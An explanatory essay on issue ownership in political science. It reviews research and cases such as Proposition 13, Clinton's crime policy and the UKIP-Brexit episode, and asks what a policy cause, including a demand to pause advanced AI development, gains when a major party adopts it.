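# Issue ownership and what a policy cause gains when a major party adopts it

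## What it means for a party to own an issue or adopt a cause

In political science, issue ownership is the link voters make between a party and a public problem. A party owns an issue when voters think it would handle the problem better than its rivals, or when it is the party they most associate with the problem. Americans tend to rate the Democratic Party higher on the environment, health care, poverty and Social Security, and the Republican Party higher on crime, national defense and terrorism, according to *The Limits of Issue Ownership in a Polarized Era*.

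Researchers have mostly studied what such a reputation does for the party, specifically whether it brings votes and which topics it leads candidates to talk about. But many issues also have a cause behind them, meaning a policy demand and the organizations and activists who press it. When a major party takes up the demand, the cause may gain new laws, voters, money and allies, or it may gain very little. How much it gains matters to any young cause still without a party, including the demand that governments pause the development of the most advanced AI.

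### Selective emphasis

The idea of ownership began as an argument about how parties compete. In the standard model of the time, which the economist Anthony Downs set out in 1957, parties argue over the same questions, taking positions on a scale such as left to right, and each voter picks the nearest party. Budge and Farlie (1983), in *Explaining and Predicting Elections*, looked at postwar elections in 23 democracies and concluded that real parties mostly stress the topics on which they already have a good reputation and say little about the rest. Political scientists call this selective emphasis. The theory built on it is called saliency theory because it holds that parties compete over salience, which is how important an issue is to voters at a given time compared with other issues.

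Much of the evidence comes from election programmes. Budge (1992), in *Postwar Issues in 23 Democracies*, reported that only about 10 percent of the sentences in these documents refer to another party. Most of the rest stress the urgency of a problem, such as unemployment or law and order, and describe the party's own record on it. Budge's explanation is that politicians assume most voters see one obviously right course on each issue and know which party will follow it, for example that the left will expand social services and the right will be tough on offenders. If they are right, arguing with an opponent gains little, and the party whose issues dominate the campaign wins the election. Budge and Farlie tested this by predicting election results in advance from press accounts of the prominent issues, with what Budge later called a fair degree of success.

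The pattern is less clean than the early work suggested. *The Conceptualisation and Measurement of Issue Ownership* (Walgrave, Tresch and Lefevere, 2015) cites many later studies in which rivals frequently address each other's issues. In Budge's account, specific pledges were rare in the programmes and appeared almost only in marginal areas. This matters to anyone with a policy demand, because a party can spend pages on a problem without promising anything specific about it.

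### A reputation for handling problems

Petrocik (1996), in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, applied the idea to American presidential elections between 1960 and 1992, comparing campaign news coverage, the problems voters named as important, and the vote. Candidates stressed different problems, and election results followed the problems voters considered important. Petrocik says a party owns an issue when voters see it as better able to "handle" a problem facing the country. He defines handling as "the ability to resolve a problem of concern to voters" (quoted in Stubager and Slothuus, 2012, *What Are the Sources of Political Parties' Issue Ownership?*). A party earns this reputation through a long record of attention and initiative, which persuades voters that it is sincere about the problem and committed to doing something about it.

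Petrocik also thought that most voters do not mind how a problem gets fixed, as long as it gets fixed. That suits a party very well because it can choose the solution, but it is less helpful to advocates of a cause, who usually want a particular one.

The definition combines the belief that a party is able to handle an issue with the belief that it cares about the issue. Walgrave and colleagues found the same combination in most of the 35 recent studies they reviewed. They distinguish competence ownership, the belief that a party would handle an issue better than its rivals, from associative ownership, the spontaneous link voters make between a party and an issue, whether or not they think the party handles it well.

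Voters can associate a party with an issue without considering it the best party to handle that issue, as the Flemish Greens show. In *The Associative Dimension of Issue Ownership*, Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch (2012) asked Flemish voters which party came to mind when they thought about the environment, adding that it need not be the party whose position they liked best. In a web panel of 6,624 people, 95 percent named the Greens. (The panel was not representative; in a smaller survey that was, the figure was 87 percent.) Yet when the panel scored each party's suitability to deal with the environment, only 59 percent gave the Greens the highest score, alone or tied. Many people thought of the Greens first but considered the Liberals or the Christian Democrats at least as suitable.

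This gap is probably smaller in two-party systems. Both American parties have governed often enough to build a record on the issues they talk about, whereas a small European party may never have held office.

### Consensus issues and position issues

Crime is a consensus issue because nearly everyone wants less of it, and parties compete over who would give it priority and who would handle it well. Abortion is a position issue, on which people want opposite outcomes. The political scientist Donald Stokes drew this distinction in 1963, and many authors follow him in calling consensus issues "valence issues".

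In *Partisan Priorities*, Egan limits issue ownership to consensus issues, where the public broadly agrees on the goal. In all 27 rounds of the General Social Survey that included the question between 1973 and 2010, for example, a majority of Americans said the country spent too little on improving and protecting health. A party that ties itself to such a goal offends almost nobody. On abortion or guns, no stance improves a party's image with everyone, and Egan argues in the chapter *Consensus Issues* (2013) that parties lose votes over the positions they take on such issues.

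Van der Brug (2017), in *Issue Ownership*, doubts that issues can be divided into those people agree on and those they disagree on, and prefers to describe them as more or less polarized at a given moment. Whether people agree depends on how abstractly the goal is stated. Everyone prefers less crime, but left and right disagree about whether to achieve it through harsher punishment or social work. Similarly, everyone prefers a clean environment, but people disagree about how much economic growth to give up for it.

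The objection is a good one, but the distinction is still useful if it is applied to a stated demand rather than a topic. Causes are mostly demands of this kind. Health care, for example, is a consensus issue in Egan's sense, but a particular plan for national health insurance may split the country.

### How researchers measure ownership

Researchers usually measure issue ownership with a single survey question. Interviewers for the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, ask which of the two parties people trust "to do a better job handling" each of several issues. Egan counts more than 6,000 questions of this type in national polls over four decades. Green and Jennings, in *Three Concepts of Issue Competence*, assembled 10,920 survey items from the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany and Australia.

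Analysts commonly boil the answers down to a net lead, the share naming one party minus the share naming the other. This throws away the people who named neither. Take two issues, with invented numbers:

| Issue | Party A | Party B | Neither or don't know | Net lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 50% | 40% | 10% | A by 10 |
| A new technology | 20% | 10% | 70% | A by 10 |

Party A has the same lead on both issues, but its lead on crime is more secure. To tie on crime, party B would have to win over all of the uncommitted 10 percent. On the new technology, it needs 40 of the uncommitted 70, or 57 percent of them, and one good speech or one bad accident might be enough to win them. In general, if the lead is *L* and the uncommitted share is *U*, party B ties when it wins a fraction 1/2 + *L*/(2*U*) of the uncommitted. As *U* grows, this fraction falls toward one half, and the lead protects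 party A less. With so many people uncommitted on the new technology, it would be odd to say that party A owns that issue.

"Neither" and "don't know" are also different answers. Someone who sees no difference between the parties may have watched both for years, while someone who doesn't know may never have thought about the matter. Question wording shifts people between these groups. Some American pollsters add "or don't you think there's any difference between them?", and others just ask for a choice. Stubager and Slothuus gave Danish voters a "No difference" option and then left the "don't know" answers out of their analysis, which is normal for old issues but risky for new ones. The uncommitted share varies a good deal even among established issues. In the representative Flemish survey, 3 percent said that no party came to mind on the environment, compared with 25 percent on culture.

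A net lead also doesn't show when the public loses faith in both parties. If party A fell from 50 to 20 percent and party B fell from 40 to 10, the lead would still be 10 points. Green and Jennings avoid this problem by tracking each party's ratings separately.

People who name a party as "best at handling" an issue may not be judging its competence. Party supporters tend to name their own party on almost every issue, and people also name the party they agree with. Walgrave and colleagues, in their review, describe a study in which two researchers interviewed 20 Austrians in depth about the question. Many had based their answers on the party's position or on how much it seemed to care. Stubager (2018), in *What Is Issue Ownership and How Should We Measure It?*, tested the standard question experimentally and concluded that it lacks validity. Van der Brug would drop issue competence from models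 of voting.

Survey answers about how well parties handle issues probably reflect more than party loyalty. Green and Jennings found that a party's supporters, its opponents and independents tend to rank its strengths and weaknesses in the same order, even though supporters rate it higher throughout. Loyalty alone would not produce a shared ranking. The answers therefore carry some information about reputation, but a party's rating on one issue compared with its other issues is more informative than its lead over a rival on any single issue.

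### Ownership, adoption and a party home

Issue ownership is an asset of the party. It consists of voters' beliefs, and any benefit to the party comes at elections. A major party adopts a cause when its leaders take up the cause's demand as the party's own position. A cause has a party home when it has a lasting place inside one major party, with influence over the platform, the candidates and the agenda. Leaders can adopt a demand in one speech and forget it by the next election, but a party home outlasts the leaders who first let the cause in.

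The American anti-tax movement eventually had all of these. Republicans had long put balanced budgets ahead of lower taxes. In the late 1960s the California activist Howard Jarvis began working with the state's Republicans on tax limits, and in 1978 California voters passed his Proposition 13, which wrote strict limits on property-tax increases into the state constitution. Meanwhile, Republicans in Congress had rallied behind a 1977 bill to cut income tax rates by about 30 percent. It had little chance then, but four years later it became the core of President Reagan's tax cuts. Surveys from 1981 to 2012 consistently put Republicans ahead on handling taxes. Egan, whose account this is, adds that the party's one notable lapse, the 1990 budget deal in which President George H. W. Bush accepted tax increases, left conservatives furious. Between Bush's defeat in 1992 and 2012, no Republican in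 Congress voted for a broad-based tax increase.

But owning an issue and adopting a cause don't always go together. In 2003 a Republican Congress added prescription drugs to Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, even though Democrats owned health care, and their ownership of the issue hardly changed. Democrats had led on health in Gallup's polls since 1945, but that did not settle which plan the party's allies would accept. In the mid-1970s labor unions helped kill a national health insurance plan that Senator Edward Kennedy had cosponsored, because it did not go far enough toward universal coverage. On abortion, Egan argues that neither party can own the issue in the usual sense, yet both take positions that activists care about intensely.

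A poll showing that voters trust a party on an issue is not evidence that any cause has gained anything. Egan finds that parties legislate and spend more on the issues they own, but the laws they pass may not be the ones the cause wanted.

When a party adopts a cause, the cause might gain legislative priority, votes, money or organization, and it can gain in one of these areas while losing in another. Legislative priority is a claim on limited government effort, visible in floor time, committee work, spending and enacted law. Votes can come from citizens who follow their party's lead and from members of Congress who follow their leaders. Money means funds that reach the cause's own organizations, not funds the cause raises for candidates. Organization covers staff, volunteers, local chapters and the working relationships that let a group act again next year.

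### Showing that adoption caused the gain

Parties tend to adopt causes that are already rising, so it is hard to tell how much a party's support helps. The tax cuts of 1981 came after Republicans embraced the anti-tax movement, but also after Proposition 13 and more than thirty years in which Gallup nearly always found that a majority of Americans considered their federal income tax too high. Some tax cut might well have passed without the alliance. Events also make a party's effect hard to isolate. Budge found that in the long run campaign issues seem to arise from the objective problems facing governments, so a war or a recession can increase both a party's interest in a demand and the demand's chances of success.

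A simple before-and-after comparison will therefore flatter the party. Suppose a bill has been gaining 10 cosponsors a year, a party adopts the demand, and over the next two years the bill gains 40. The trend alone would have supplied 20. Only the other 20 are even candidates for an effect of adoption, and if a similar bill that no party adopted also sped up by 10 over the same two years, the estimate drops to 10. The comparison is only as good as the match between the two bills, and historical causes rarely come in matched pairs. (All these numbers are invented.)

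Better evidence comes from cases where adoption depended on something other than the cause's popularity, such as an unexpected primary result or a change of leader. If adoption matters, the cause should also do better when the adopting party narrowly wins power than when it narrowly loses. If it advances at the same pace under either party, rising public support is the likelier explanation. Legislators' votes are also useful evidence if members of the adopting party move further toward the cause than opinion in their own districts would predict. Losses in the other party have to be counted too, because a cause that gains twenty supporters in one party and loses twenty in the other has no more votes than before.

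### The pause demand

The pause demand is that governments halt development of the most advanced AI systems, either temporarily or until developers meet set safety conditions. It is narrower than a wish for safe AI, which almost anyone could endorse and either party could stress without committing to a halt. Safe AI looks like a consensus issue under the test applied above to health care, while a pause is a position on which people can want opposite outcomes.

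## How a party gains, keeps or loses a reputation for an issue

Petrocik traced parties' reputations to two sources, one slow and one fast. The slow source is the party's constituency, the social groups that have long supported it. A party that depends on union members' votes works on wages and pensions for decades, and people outside the unions notice this too. A party's social base changes slowly, so the reputation built on it does too.

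A party can gain a reputation for an issue quickly when the other side fails in government. Under any government, a war can go badly, prices can soar or officials can take bribes. Voters who blame the party in power will often trust its opponent more on that problem for a while, even though the opponent may have done nothing to earn that trust. Petrocik calls this a "lease" on the issue. The older reputation tends to return once the anger fades.

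A party's reason for taking up a cause can affect how long its interest lasts. The party has a reason to stay interested after a bad election if the cause's supporters belong to its constituency, but it may lose interest once a government blunder has passed if that blunder was its only reason for taking up the problem.

### What Danish voters went by

Stubager and Slothuus tested whether voters use such cues or just name the party they already like. They used a survey of 4,018 Danes taken after the November 2007 election. Respondents said whether a Social Democratic or a right-wing government would be better at protecting the environment, securing law and order, distributing wealth justly and keeping taxes down.

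The test compared four explanations for ownership. The first two were the respondent's party identification and own attitude on the issue, either of which would make ownership little more than a by-product of liking a party. The third was the respondent's view of how things had gone over the past three years. The fourth, used only for the two economic issues, was the respondent's view of which side best represented the lowest-income groups and which best represented the well-off. Every answer ran from 0 (most left-wing) to 1 (most right-wing), and praise for recent performance counted as right-wing because the right was in office. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the probability of naming the right-wing government as better when one answer moves from 0 to 1 and the others stay fixed. "n.s." marks effects whose 95 percent confidence interval includes zero.

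| Answer that changes | Environment | Law and order | Just distribution | Low taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party identification | +44 | +60 | +40 | +44 |
| Own attitude | +15 | +33 | +5 (n.s.) | +15 |
| Recent performance | +29 | +24 | +44 | +51 |
| Who represents the lowest-income groups | not tested | not tested | +18 | +6 (n.s.) |
| Who represents the well-off | not tested | not tested | −3 (n.s.) | +32 |

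Party identification has a logistic coefficient of 4.64 on just distribution, so moving from strong identification with the left to strong identification with the right multiplies the odds of choosing the right-wing government over the Social Democratic one by about 100 (*e* to the power 4.64). The coefficient for representing the lowest-income groups is 1.58, which multiplies the same odds by almost five.

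In the last two rows, seeing the right as representing the poor raised its standing on distribution, and seeing it as representing the well-off raised its standing on taxes. Party loyalty alone would not produce this difference between issues.

Some of the figures are less reliable than others. The performance question on the two economic issues named the prime minister's government, which probably inflated its effect. On the environment, the survey used both a version naming the government and a neutral one, and their coefficients were 5.52 and 3.41. The 32-point effect on taxes depends on only 6 percent of respondents, or roughly 220 people, because the other 94 percent said the right best represented the well-off. A single survey also cannot rule out that some people credit a party with representing the poor because they already trust it on redistribution.

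### What a party can do for itself

Within one term, a party can change what it talks about but not its constituency. Stiers and Dassonneville (2024), in *How parties can shape their competence reputations*, measured how much changing emphasis helps a party's reputation for competence, using data on 130 parties in 18 countries from 1969 to 2019. They built on Egan's comparison of priorities, policies and performance in the United States. Their models compare each party with itself on the same issue at different elections, which removes the effect of any permanent advantage the party has.

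When an opposition party gave an issue one more percentage point of its manifesto, the share of voters calling the party the most competent on that issue rose by about 0.18 points. By that estimate, raising the environment's share of the manifesto from 5 to 15 percent would bring the party less than two points. Governing parties gained nothing detectable from extra attention, and results mattered more for them. Each one-point fall in unemployment went with a gain of about 1.9 points in their reputation on unemployment, or 2.6 points for the party that held the labor ministry. When unemployment rose, opposition parties gained instead, which fits Petrocik's idea of a lease.

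Stiers and Dassonneville followed this with an experiment in which 1,600 Dutch respondents chose between invented parties. Respondents preferred parties that made the issue their main priority, and they were less likely to choose parties described as extreme. Descriptions of past performance had no clear effect, but respondents seem to have misread them. An opposition party can therefore gain more than a governing one by taking up a neglected demand, though it gains less if the demand makes it look extreme.

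### How stable ownership is

Parties usually keep the issues they own. *How Stable Is Political Parties' Issue Ownership* (Seeberg 2017) examined 35 issues in 17 countries and found more stability than change over time, with similar patterns across countries. Seeberg's later article, *How political parties' issue ownerships reduce to spatial proximity*, explains ownership mainly by a party's position rather than its competence. The party that sides with the median voter, the one in the middle when voters line up by opinion, tends to own the issue, and emphasizing the issue helps only by making the party's position credible. If so, a party that adopts an unpopular demand could damage its reputation on the issue it hoped to claim.

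Green and Jennings found more movement, partly because they used a different measure. In *Three Concepts of Issue Competence* they ranked each party's issues against one another and counted a change only when an issue moved at least two places into or out of the party's top third and stayed there for at least two election cycles. Even by this strict rule, they found many gains and losses in the United States, Britain and Germany. Parties seldom regained the issues they lost, but their rivals seldom took those issues over. Running the government well fell from the Republicans' best issue in 1976–1980 to their eleventh best in 2008–2012, yet for most of that time it was also among the Democrats' weaker issues.

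The clearest case of an issue passing from one party to another was in Britain. Jobs and labor relations were Labour's best issue in the 1974–1979 cycle, which ended in a winter of strikes. By 1983–1987 the issue had fallen to fifth for Labour and risen to third for the Conservatives, who later lost it after 1997.

A failure on one issue can also damage a party's reputation on many others. In September 1992 Britain had to pull the pound out of the European exchange rate system, and in the following year the Conservatives' ratings dropped across policy areas. Owning an issue does not protect a party from such swings, since Green and Jennings found that parties' ratings moved about as much on their best issues as on their worst.

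*Issue Ownership Stability and Change* (Walgrave, Lefevere and Nuytemans, 2009) reports an experiment on how much a single news broadcast can change a party's reputation for an issue. The leaders of the five main Flemish parties each recorded short statements of their party's real position on six issues. The researchers inserted one or two of these statements into a real edition of Belgium's most popular television news program and showed different versions to 4,920 members of an online panel before the 2007 election. Panel members rated each party's competence on the issue from 0 to 10, two months before watching and again immediately afterwards. A control group saw the program without the inserted statements.

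When a leader spoke alone about defense, the issue no party owned, the party's rating rose by 0.33. When a leader spoke alone about a rival's issue, it rose by 0.27. Leaders who spoke about their own party's issue gained nothing, but ratings in the control group fell by 0.37 over the same period, so speaking about the issue may have prevented a loss. When a challenger and the issue's owner appeared in the same item, the challenger's rating did not change.

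Two months later, the only gain that remained was on defense, where the party whose leader had spoken alone was still 0.20 above its starting point. The effect was small and limited to one issue, and the panel was 72 percent male and unusually interested in politics. Still, it is striking that a 30-second statement had any effect after two months of a real campaign.

A party can start to gain a reputation for an unowned issue within minutes. If a governing party fails visibly, it can lose an issue on which voters judge results, such as jobs, to a rival within one or two terms. Reputations rooted in a party's constituencies may take decades to change, and a broadcast is unlikely to speed this up.

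### Campaigning on a rival's issue

Researchers call it trespassing when a party campaigns on an issue its rival owns. The party usually aims to avoid losing votes over the issue, which is easier than taking ownership of it. Bill Clinton's handling of crime is the standard example. Republicans had long attacked Democrats as soft on criminals, and in 1992 Clinton answered by supporting the death penalty and promising 100,000 more police officers.

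The political scientist David Holian traced how politicians talked about crime between 1981 and 2000. Clinton shifted the argument from punishing criminals toward preventing crime, and news coverage came to reflect the new emphasis. Walgrave and colleagues say Holian's 2004 study shows that Clinton took the issue from the Republicans by repeatedly demonstrating his commitment to law and order. According to The Democratic Strategist, Republicans complained constantly that Clinton was "stealing our issues".

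The polling suggests that he borrowed it. The rankings in *Three Concepts of Issue Competence* show where law and order stood among each party's own issues:

| Election cycle | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–1992 | 11th of 12 | 6th of 12 |
| 1992–1996 | 9th of 13 | 9th of 13 |
| 1996–2000 | 9th of 12 | 5th of 12 |
| 2000–2004 | 11th of 13 | 6th of 13 |
| 2004–2008 | 13th of 13 | 5th of 13 |

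Crime became a somewhat smaller weakness for the Democrats while Clinton was in office, and for one cycle it was an unusually poor issue for the Republicans. But it never became a Democratic strength, and within a few years it was the Democrats' worst issue. Clinton did not fully escape the party's old reputation on crime. *Crime and Presidential Accountability* (Noble, Reeves and Webster) found that White Americans who were anxious about crime punished him and Obama more severely than Republican presidents.

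The Democrats' crime policy lasted longer than their reputation on the issue. The crime law that Clinton signed in 1994 paid for police and prevention programs, but it also paid for prisons and extended the federal death penalty. Advocates of harsher punishment thus got a good part of what they wanted from a party that never came to own their issue. Trespassing, in which a party takes up an issue its rival owns, can help a cause, provided the party also adopts the policies the cause's advocates want.

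### How large parties answer a small rival

Sometimes the rival on an issue is a small party built around it, such as a green or an anti-immigration party. In *Competition Between Unequals*, Meguid (2005) argued that the success of such parties depends largely on how the large parties respond. In earlier theories, a large party could win back voters only by moving its position closer to theirs. Meguid added that large parties can also change how much an issue matters to voters and which party owns it.

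A large party can dismiss a small party's issue by saying nothing about it. Voters take the silence as a sign that the issue is unimportant, and the small party loses support. If the large party instead takes the opposite side, it makes the issue more prominent and strengthens the small party's reputation for it, so the small party gains support. The large party can also accommodate the small party by adopting a similar position. This also makes the issue more prominent, but voters who care about it can now choose a party that might govern. If they find the change of position credible, the large party takes over ownership of the issue and the small party loses support.

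A large party can therefore affect a small one far from it on the political spectrum. In France in the 1980s, the Socialists kept attacking the National Front, a far-right party that competed mainly with the mainstream right. By Meguid's logic, the attacks kept immigration prominent and cost the Socialists' main opponents votes. Meguid's book *Party Competition between Unequals* (2008) describes this as manipulating the salience and ownership of the newcomer's issue. Accommodation works best before voters have firmly linked the issue to the small party.

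Meguid set out to explain votes for parties, but the three responses rank differently when judged by their effect on the cause behind the party. Dismissal hurts both the small party and its cause. Opposition gives the small party votes but also gives the cause a powerful enemy. Accommodation is the worst response for the small party, though it may be the best for the cause.

### The promise of an EU referendum

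In January 2013 Britain's Conservative prime minister, David Cameron, promised a referendum on European Union membership if his party won the next election. He was under pressure from the UK Independence Party (UKIP), founded in 1993 to take the country out of the EU. UKIP had won 3.1 percent of the vote and no seats at the 2010 general election, but it was climbing in the polls. Cameron also faced pressure from within his own party, as about 80 Conservative members of Parliament had defied the leadership in October 2011 to vote for a referendum.

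Cameron's promise of a referendum did not shrink UKIP at first. UKIP came first in the 2014 elections to the European Parliament and took 12.6 percent of the vote in the 2015 general election. One likely reason is that Cameron had adopted only half of UKIP's demand. He offered a vote on leaving but hoped to stay, and he later campaigned to remain. Anyone who wanted to leave still had a reason to prefer UKIP.

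The Conservatives' promise of a referendum helped the cause of leaving the EU far more than it helped UKIP. In 2015 UKIP won 3.9 million votes but only one seat, which was not enough to bring about a referendum. The Conservatives won a majority and had to hold the vote they had promised. In June 2016, 52 percent voted to leave. The new prime minister, Theresa May, then committed the government to leaving, and UKIP's vote share fell to 1.8 percent in the 2017 election.

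That collapse fits Meguid's theory, but UKIP had also just achieved its purpose and lost its best-known leader, Nigel Farage. The events of 2019 are stronger evidence. May missed the planned departure date in March, and two months later Farage's new Brexit Party won the European Parliament elections with about 31 percent of the vote, while the Conservatives got 9. Boris Johnson then became prime minister on a promise to leave quickly. In the December general election, the Brexit Party won 2 percent and no seats, and the Conservatives won a majority of 80. The swing exaggerates the change in support, because voters use European elections to protest at little risk and Farage's party had withdrawn from the seats the Conservatives already held. Even so, supporters of leaving seem to have stayed with the Conservatives only while they believed the party would take Britain out of the EU.

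By the time Britain left the EU in January 2020, supporters of leaving had secured a referendum and a governing party committed to the result. UKIP had lost its voters and its leader, and it no longer had a reason to exist.

### An issue that no party owns

No party owns a new issue at first, and the first party to claim it will not necessarily become its owner. In *How a New Issue Becomes an Owned Issue*, De Bruycker and Walgrave (2013) studied the financial crisis of 2008–2009 as a new issue in Flanders. They surveyed about 1,200 people and coded 24,500 newspaper articles. The Liberals and the Christian Democrats, both in the federal government, each came to mind for more than 30 percent of respondents when they thought about the crisis, far more than for any other party. These two parties also appeared most often in newspaper reports about the crisis.

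People who followed the news more closely were also more likely to name a governing party on the crisis. There was no such link on six older issues, including taxes and unemployment. Voters already had an idea of who stood for those issues, but they had little besides the news to go on for the crisis. De Bruycker and Walgrave measured only the association and could not separate the effect of coverage from the effect of approval of the government's handling of the crisis.

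On an unowned issue such as AI, the theory therefore predicts that voters will first think of the party in power, because the government has to respond and reporters cover what it does. Whether they also come to trust that party will depend on the results. A visible failure would give the opposition a temporary advantage, or "lease", on the issue, even if it had proposed nothing. To keep the issue after that, a party would need to give it years of attention, hold a position that most voters can accept and, ideally, have a social group whose interests it is known to defend.

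Speaking first would help a party, but it would not stop the other party from gaining too. When two Flemish leaders talked about defense in the same news item, their parties' ratings rose by an average of 0.34, about as much as when one leader appeared alone. Two parties can therefore both gain credibility on a new issue without either coming to own it.

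## Whether owned issues get legislative priority

A party's reputation on an issue does little for a cause unless the party acts on the issue in office. Members of Congress introduce more than 10,000 bills in a typical two-year term but have time for only a handful of large ones. How much a cause gains when a party adopts it therefore depends a good deal on whether parties reserve that time for the issues they own.

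### Why voters credit one party

Egan wanted to explain why Americans mostly trusted each party with the same issues in the 2000s as in the 1970s. Earlier researchers had offered three explanations: voters might like the party's policies on those issues, the party might get better results on them, or it might give them higher priority, passing laws and spending money on them when it wins.

Egan (2013), in *Ruling Out the Policy and Performance Hypotheses*, tested whether policy positions explain issue ownership, using four decades of surveys in which people placed themselves and both parties on the same issue scales. If they did, the typical voter would stand closer to the Democrats on health care and jobs, and closer to the Republicans on crime and the military. The surveys showed hardly any such pattern. On jobs, the typical voter was more likely to agree with the Republicans, and on foreign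 policy with the Democrats.

Egan compared ownership with crime rates, air quality, taxes, health outcomes and other measures of national conditions. On most issues, ownership was unrelated to whether conditions improved while the party voters trusted on the issue held power. This seems to conflict with Stiers and Dassonneville, who found that a governing party's reputation on unemployment rises when unemployment falls. The two findings can both be true if results change a party's reputation for a few years but something else determines its long-run level.

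*How Issue Ownership Distorts American Politics* (Egan 2013) reports that when a party comes to power in Washington, it devotes more major legislation and more new spending to the issues it owns. Egan took his data on legislation from *Divided We Govern* (1991), in which the political scientist David Mayhew listed the important acts of Congress since 1947. He analyzed spending records from the White House budget office with a type of model that separates an immediate jump in spending from a slower drift toward a new level. Partisans' priorities followed the same pattern. In surveys going back forty years, both party elites and ordinary voters named their own party's issues as the most important problems and wanted more federal money for them.

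Taxes and health care are the leading examples. Republicans led four overhauls of the tax code that included large cuts, in 1981, 1986, 2001 and 2003. Democratic presidents signed nearly all the major expansions of federal health coverage, including the laws of 1965, 1996, 1997 and 2010. But Democrats held the House in 1981 and 1986, and Republicans held both chambers in 1996 and 1997, so the owning party could not have passed four of these eight laws alone. Ownership may still explain why the subjects came up.

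Some of the extra lawmaking that Egan attributes to party priorities could come from public worry instead. People may elect Democrats when they are worried about health care, and they would press any government to act on it. Separating the two explanations requires measuring public worry, as Green and Jennings later did.

### Rigidity on owned issues

The activists who keep an issue at the top of a party's agenda also limit what the party can do about it. Egan found that lawmakers respond less to shifts in public opinion on owned issues, both in the policies they pass and in the money they allocate. He attributes this to party activists, who are especially inflexible on those issues.

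Tax policy in 2012 shows how far a party can depart from public opinion on an issue it owns. In an April CNN poll, 72 percent of Americans said people making $1 million or more a year should pay at least 30 percent of their income in tax. The House Republicans' budget that spring would have cut the top income tax rate from 35 to 25 percent. Egan traces the party's position to the anti-tax movement, which by then was a set of well-funded Washington groups. The best known, Americans for Tax Reform, asked politicians to sign a pledge against any increase in income tax rates. All but 6 of the 242 House Republicans and all but 7 Republican senators had signed it.

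One of those seven, Richard Lugar of Indiana, was seeking a seventh term that year and began the primary with a comfortable lead. The Club for Growth, another anti-tax group, spent an estimated $1.7 million against him, other conservative groups joined in, and he lost to a challenger who had signed the pledge. The challenger then lost the general election to a Democrat, largely for reasons unrelated to taxes.

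Democrats acted similarly on health care. In January 2010, a Republican who had campaigned against their health bill won the special election for the late Edward Kennedy's Senate seat in Massachusetts. Democrats still passed the Affordable Care Act two months later, without any Republican votes, and they lost the House in November.

Egan regards this rigidity as a distortion of American politics, and for the average voter it is. Advocates of a cause may see it differently, because a party that ignores the polls will keep supporting their demand after it becomes unpopular. But rigidity sometimes hurts them too. In the early 1990s, criticism from labor groups that wanted a more ambitious plan helped split liberal support for President Clinton's health bill, which failed. Advocates of expanded coverage then waited until 2010 for a law on that scale.

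### How much of the agenda ownership explains

Egan's work shows that issue ownership and lawmaking are correlated. In *Party Reputations and Policy Priorities*, Green and Jennings tried to measure how much ownership matters compared with other pressures on a government. They covered the United States from 1947 to 2012 and Britain from 1950 to 2010, and sorted what governments did and talked about into eleven policy areas, such as health, defense and education. They measured the American president's priorities by the State of the Union address, the annual speech to Congress, and Congress's priorities by its laws, weighting each law by how much coverage it received in a yearly record of congressional business. For Britain, they used Acts of Parliament and the Queen's Speech, in which the government announces its bills.

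Like *Three Concepts of Issue Competence*, the study ranked each party's issues against one another, using more than 8,000 survey results. The ranking came from the previous election cycle, so the laws being studied could not have created the party's reputation on an issue. The model also included the governing party's support in the polls and the issue's salience, measured as the percentage of people who named it the country's most important problem.

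One step up the ranking went with an increase of 5.43 percentage points in an issue's share of the State of the Union address. For laws, the figure was 6.41 points. These numbers look enormous, since eleven policy areas get only about 9 percent of the agenda each on average. But they don't describe a typical year. Green and Jennings let the effect of ownership vary with salience and popularity, roughly as follows:

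Effect of one rank = *a* − *b* × (salience) − *c* × (party's popularity)

The figure of 5.43 is *a*, the effect for a party with no support on an issue nobody considers important. The effect shrinks as the party becomes more popular and reaches zero at about 50 percent support. If the decline is linear, a president whose party has 45 percent support gives an issue about half a point more for each rank, which puts roughly five points between the party's best issue and its worst. This rough calculation applies to an issue of low salience when one party holds both the presidency and the House. The difference is still sizable, but it is about a tenth of what 5.43 suggests.

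Salience also limited the effect of ownership. Ownership detectably affected the president's speech only when fewer than about 27 percent of people named the issue as the most important problem. In Congress the limit was about 25 percent. Above those levels, governments dealt with the issue whether or not they owned it. Adoption by a party should therefore help a cause most when most voters are thinking about something else. If a disaster makes the issue a widespread concern, either party is likely to act.

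Green and Jennings explain the effect of popularity by saying that a popular party can risk taking up its rival's issues, while an unpopular one relies on its core supporters. They cite a 2010 study by the political scientist Jeff Cummins, which found that presidents promote their party's issues in the State of the Union address particularly when conditions are unfavorable to them. A cause may therefore get the most attention from its party just when the party is weakest and least able to win over doubtful legislators.

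The results were less solid for laws than for speeches. When Green and Jennings replaced their ranking with the more usual net lead, the effect on the president's speech remained, but the effect on laws disappeared in both countries. In Britain, a simple model of Acts of Parliament gave a negative effect, which turned positive only after they added popularity and its interactions. They also found that divided government, in which different parties hold the presidency and the House, weakens the effect of ownership less than Egan had reported.

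#### Evidence from budgets

A year before Egan's book appeared, Epp, Lovett and Baumgartner (2012), in *Searching for Election Effects in US Policymaking and Spending*, looked for the same pattern and found almost no sign of it. They assigned each of some 60 categories of federal spending to the party that earlier researchers had associated with it, such as health and education to the Democrats and defense and policing to the Republicans. They counted a change as consistent with the president's party if one of that party's categories grew faster than the total budget, or if one of the rival party's categories grew more slowly than the total budget.

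Of more than 3,600 spending changes between 1947 and 2008, 24 percent were consistent with the priorities of the president's party, 24 percent were inconsistent, and the rest were neutral. In the rare periods when the president's party also controlled the House and had enough senators to overcome a filibuster, 28 percent were consistent and 21 percent were inconsistent. Presidents did not get better at steering money toward their party's priorities later in their terms.

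Defense spending shows how a short period can mislead about whether parties put their own issues first. Spending on this Republican issue grew by about $100 billion, or 20 percent, during President Reagan's first term. Epp, Lovett and Baumgartner (2014) point out that the increase continued a trend that began under President Carter, a Democrat, and that Reagan made relatively large cuts in his second term. They found no more sign of party priorities when they extended their count to Britain, Denmark, France and 25 other wealthy democracies. Greece had the highest share of changes consistent with party priorities, at almost 40 percent, while South Korea's share was under 20 percent.

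Their explanation is that most of the budget is already committed when a new government takes office. Social Security and Medicare grow as the population ages, and wars drive up defense spending under either party. Even a party with firm priorities has to respond to unexpected events. President George W. Bush, a Republican, oversaw the largest government intervention in the private economy in decades because a financial crisis broke out while he was in office.

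The budget test is crude, however. It gives a small program the same weight as a huge one, and it counts air transportation and the running costs of Congress as Democratic priorities. A stricter classification did not change the results much. A cause might also win a new regulation without changing spending in any category.

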